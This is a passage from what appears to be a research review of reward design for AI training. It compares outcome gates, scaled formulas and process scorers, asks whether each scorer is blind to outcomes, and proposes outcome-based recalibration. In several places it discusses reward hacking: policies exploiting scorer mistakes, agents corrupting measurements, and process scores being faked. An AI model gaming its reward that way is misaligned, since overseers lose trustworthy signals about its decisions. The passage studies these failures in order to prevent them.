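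More data does not remove a gate's bias against worthwhile risks. Suppose a venture has a 40% chance of gaining 5 and a 60% chance of losing 1, so it gains 1.4 on average. A safer project has a 90% chance of gaining 0.5 and a 10% chance of losing 0.5, so it gains 0.4 on average. If both proposals score 0.9 for reasoning, the gate gives an average reward of 0.36 for the venture and 0.81 for the safer project. An AI system trained this way would learn to choose the safer project, even though it gains less on average. The scaled formula avoids this particular mistake because it accounts for the size of a gain. Its average reward is 2.14 for the venture and 0.58 for the safer project.

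A weighted sum is a better starting point when luck matters, because a sound decision still earns process credit if the outcome is bad. The weight on the outcome should fall as luck increases, as in the earlier statistical model. But the process score must be hard to fake, as Verma's search agent showed.

Developers can sometimes measure how much luck a task involves by repeating the same action. If a program gets the same test results every time, a failure is probably due to the program itself. If an identical sales message succeeds with one customer and fails with the next, an outcome gate would penalize messages for things the sender couldn't control.

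### Whether the process scorer was blind

A process score can reflect the outcome even when the formula appears to separate the two. The scorer may have access to the result when it rates the reasoning, or it may have been trained on results.

| Study | Did the scorer know the result? | How the scorer got its standards |
|---|---|---|
| Palandye and colleagues | Not directly, but its reference steps lead to the right answer | Fixed matching rule |
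| Li and colleagues | Not directly, but its reference steps lead to the right answer | Fixed matching rule |
| Tu and colleagues | Yes | Instructions to a general language model |
| Verma | No | Fixed rules about searches and retrieved text |
| Agrawal and colleagues | No | At least one of the two scorers learned from outcomes |
| Rezaei Ravari and colleagues | No | Trained to predict success |
| Sun and colleagues | Returns were not among its listed inputs | Instructions to a general language model |

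Tu and colleagues' judge can consult a reference solution, and it decides whether a proof is correct and rates its reasoning in the same response. Its low ratings for wrong answers are therefore not independent evidence that the reasoning was poor. This has little effect on rewards while the gate sets the reward for wrong answers to zero, but it is a problem when researchers use those ratings to study what happens without the gate.

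Rezaei Ravari and colleagues' scorer is blind in a stricter sense, because it rates each step using only the problem and the solution so far. Changing the later text did not change its earlier ratings. However, it estimates the probability that the solution will succeed, so its ratings reflect how solutions tend to end. Math-Shepherd, one of the scorers Agrawal and colleagues used, also learned from such estimates. A common way to produce them is to complete a partial solution many times and count how often the final answer is right.

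Learning from outcomes in this way need not cause outcome bias if the scorer has enough cases for luck to average out. With too few, it may rate lucky decisions as good. The scorer will also copy any flaw in the measure of success, such as tests that are too easy.

In the share-trading study, withholding the return from the judge's instructions does not blind it to the outcome if the model learned how those shares performed from news in its training data. A developer could check by asking the judge to predict the returns. If its predictions are much better than the information available at the time would allow, it isn't blind to the outcome.

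### Using outcomes only to correct the scorer

Developers could instead keep outcomes out of individual rewards. The AI system would earn a process score for each decision from a scorer that doesn't see the outcome, and the developers would use accumulated outcomes only to correct the scorer. Drug regulators do something similar when they use the true diagnosis to assess readers' accuracy without changing any reading.

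The reward for a decision might then be

R = average outcome of past decisions with the same process score and similar features

The features might include the plan's length or the type of method. A careful decision that failed would keep nearly all its credit, because its result would be only one of hundreds in the average.

The features are necessary because correcting every score by the same amount would have no effect. If the scorer overrates all decisions by 0.2, subtracting 0.2 from each leaves the differences between attempts unchanged, so GRPO trains the model in the same way. Agrawal and colleagues prove that this also holds for their step credits, and that multiplying all of them by the same positive number changes nothing. A useful correction has to change how some decisions compare with others. For example, if long plans do worse than short ones with the same score, the scorer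 should rate long plans lower.

The number of results needed for such a correction depends on how much luck affects profit. Suppose long plans earn £15,000 less per contract than short plans with the same score, and luck typically changes the profit on each contract by £200,000. With 400 contracts of each kind, the standard error of the difference would be about £14,000, so the developers couldn't tell whether the difference came from the scorer or from luck. They would need about 1,400 contracts of each kind for the difference to be twice its standard error.

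An AI system that can practise in a simulator might produce that many results in a day, but a company signing timber contracts might never get that many. The scorer's errors on unfamiliar plans would be especially hard to correct, because few people have tried such plans. Conditions may also change before enough results arrive. A scorer corrected during a rising market, for instance, might start to give high scores to risks that are disastrous in a falling one.

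Recalibration also lets any flaw in the measured result back into the reward, though more slowly than a gate does. If an agent can corrupt the measurement across many tasks, the average will be corrupt too. Recalibration would therefore violate MONA's ban on using observed consequences.

None of these studies tests a reward that uses outcomes only to recalibrate the scorer. Process reward models that learn to predict success come closest, but here they stay fixed while the policy trains. Agrawal and colleagues propose, as future work, improving the scorer and the policy together. Their small model's poor results with process scores alone suggest that a fixed scorer may not be enough, since the policy can learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes. It is unknown whether recalibrating the scorer regularly would prevent this, or how often that would be necessary.

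Researchers could use a simulated market to test whether models trained on a regularly recalibrated process score learn to make better decisions or only find a different way to score well, because they could set the true quality of each choice and control the amount of luck. They could train one group of models on returns, another on the scaled formula, a third on a fixed process score and a fourth on the recalibrated score, then test all four groups on choices of known quality.
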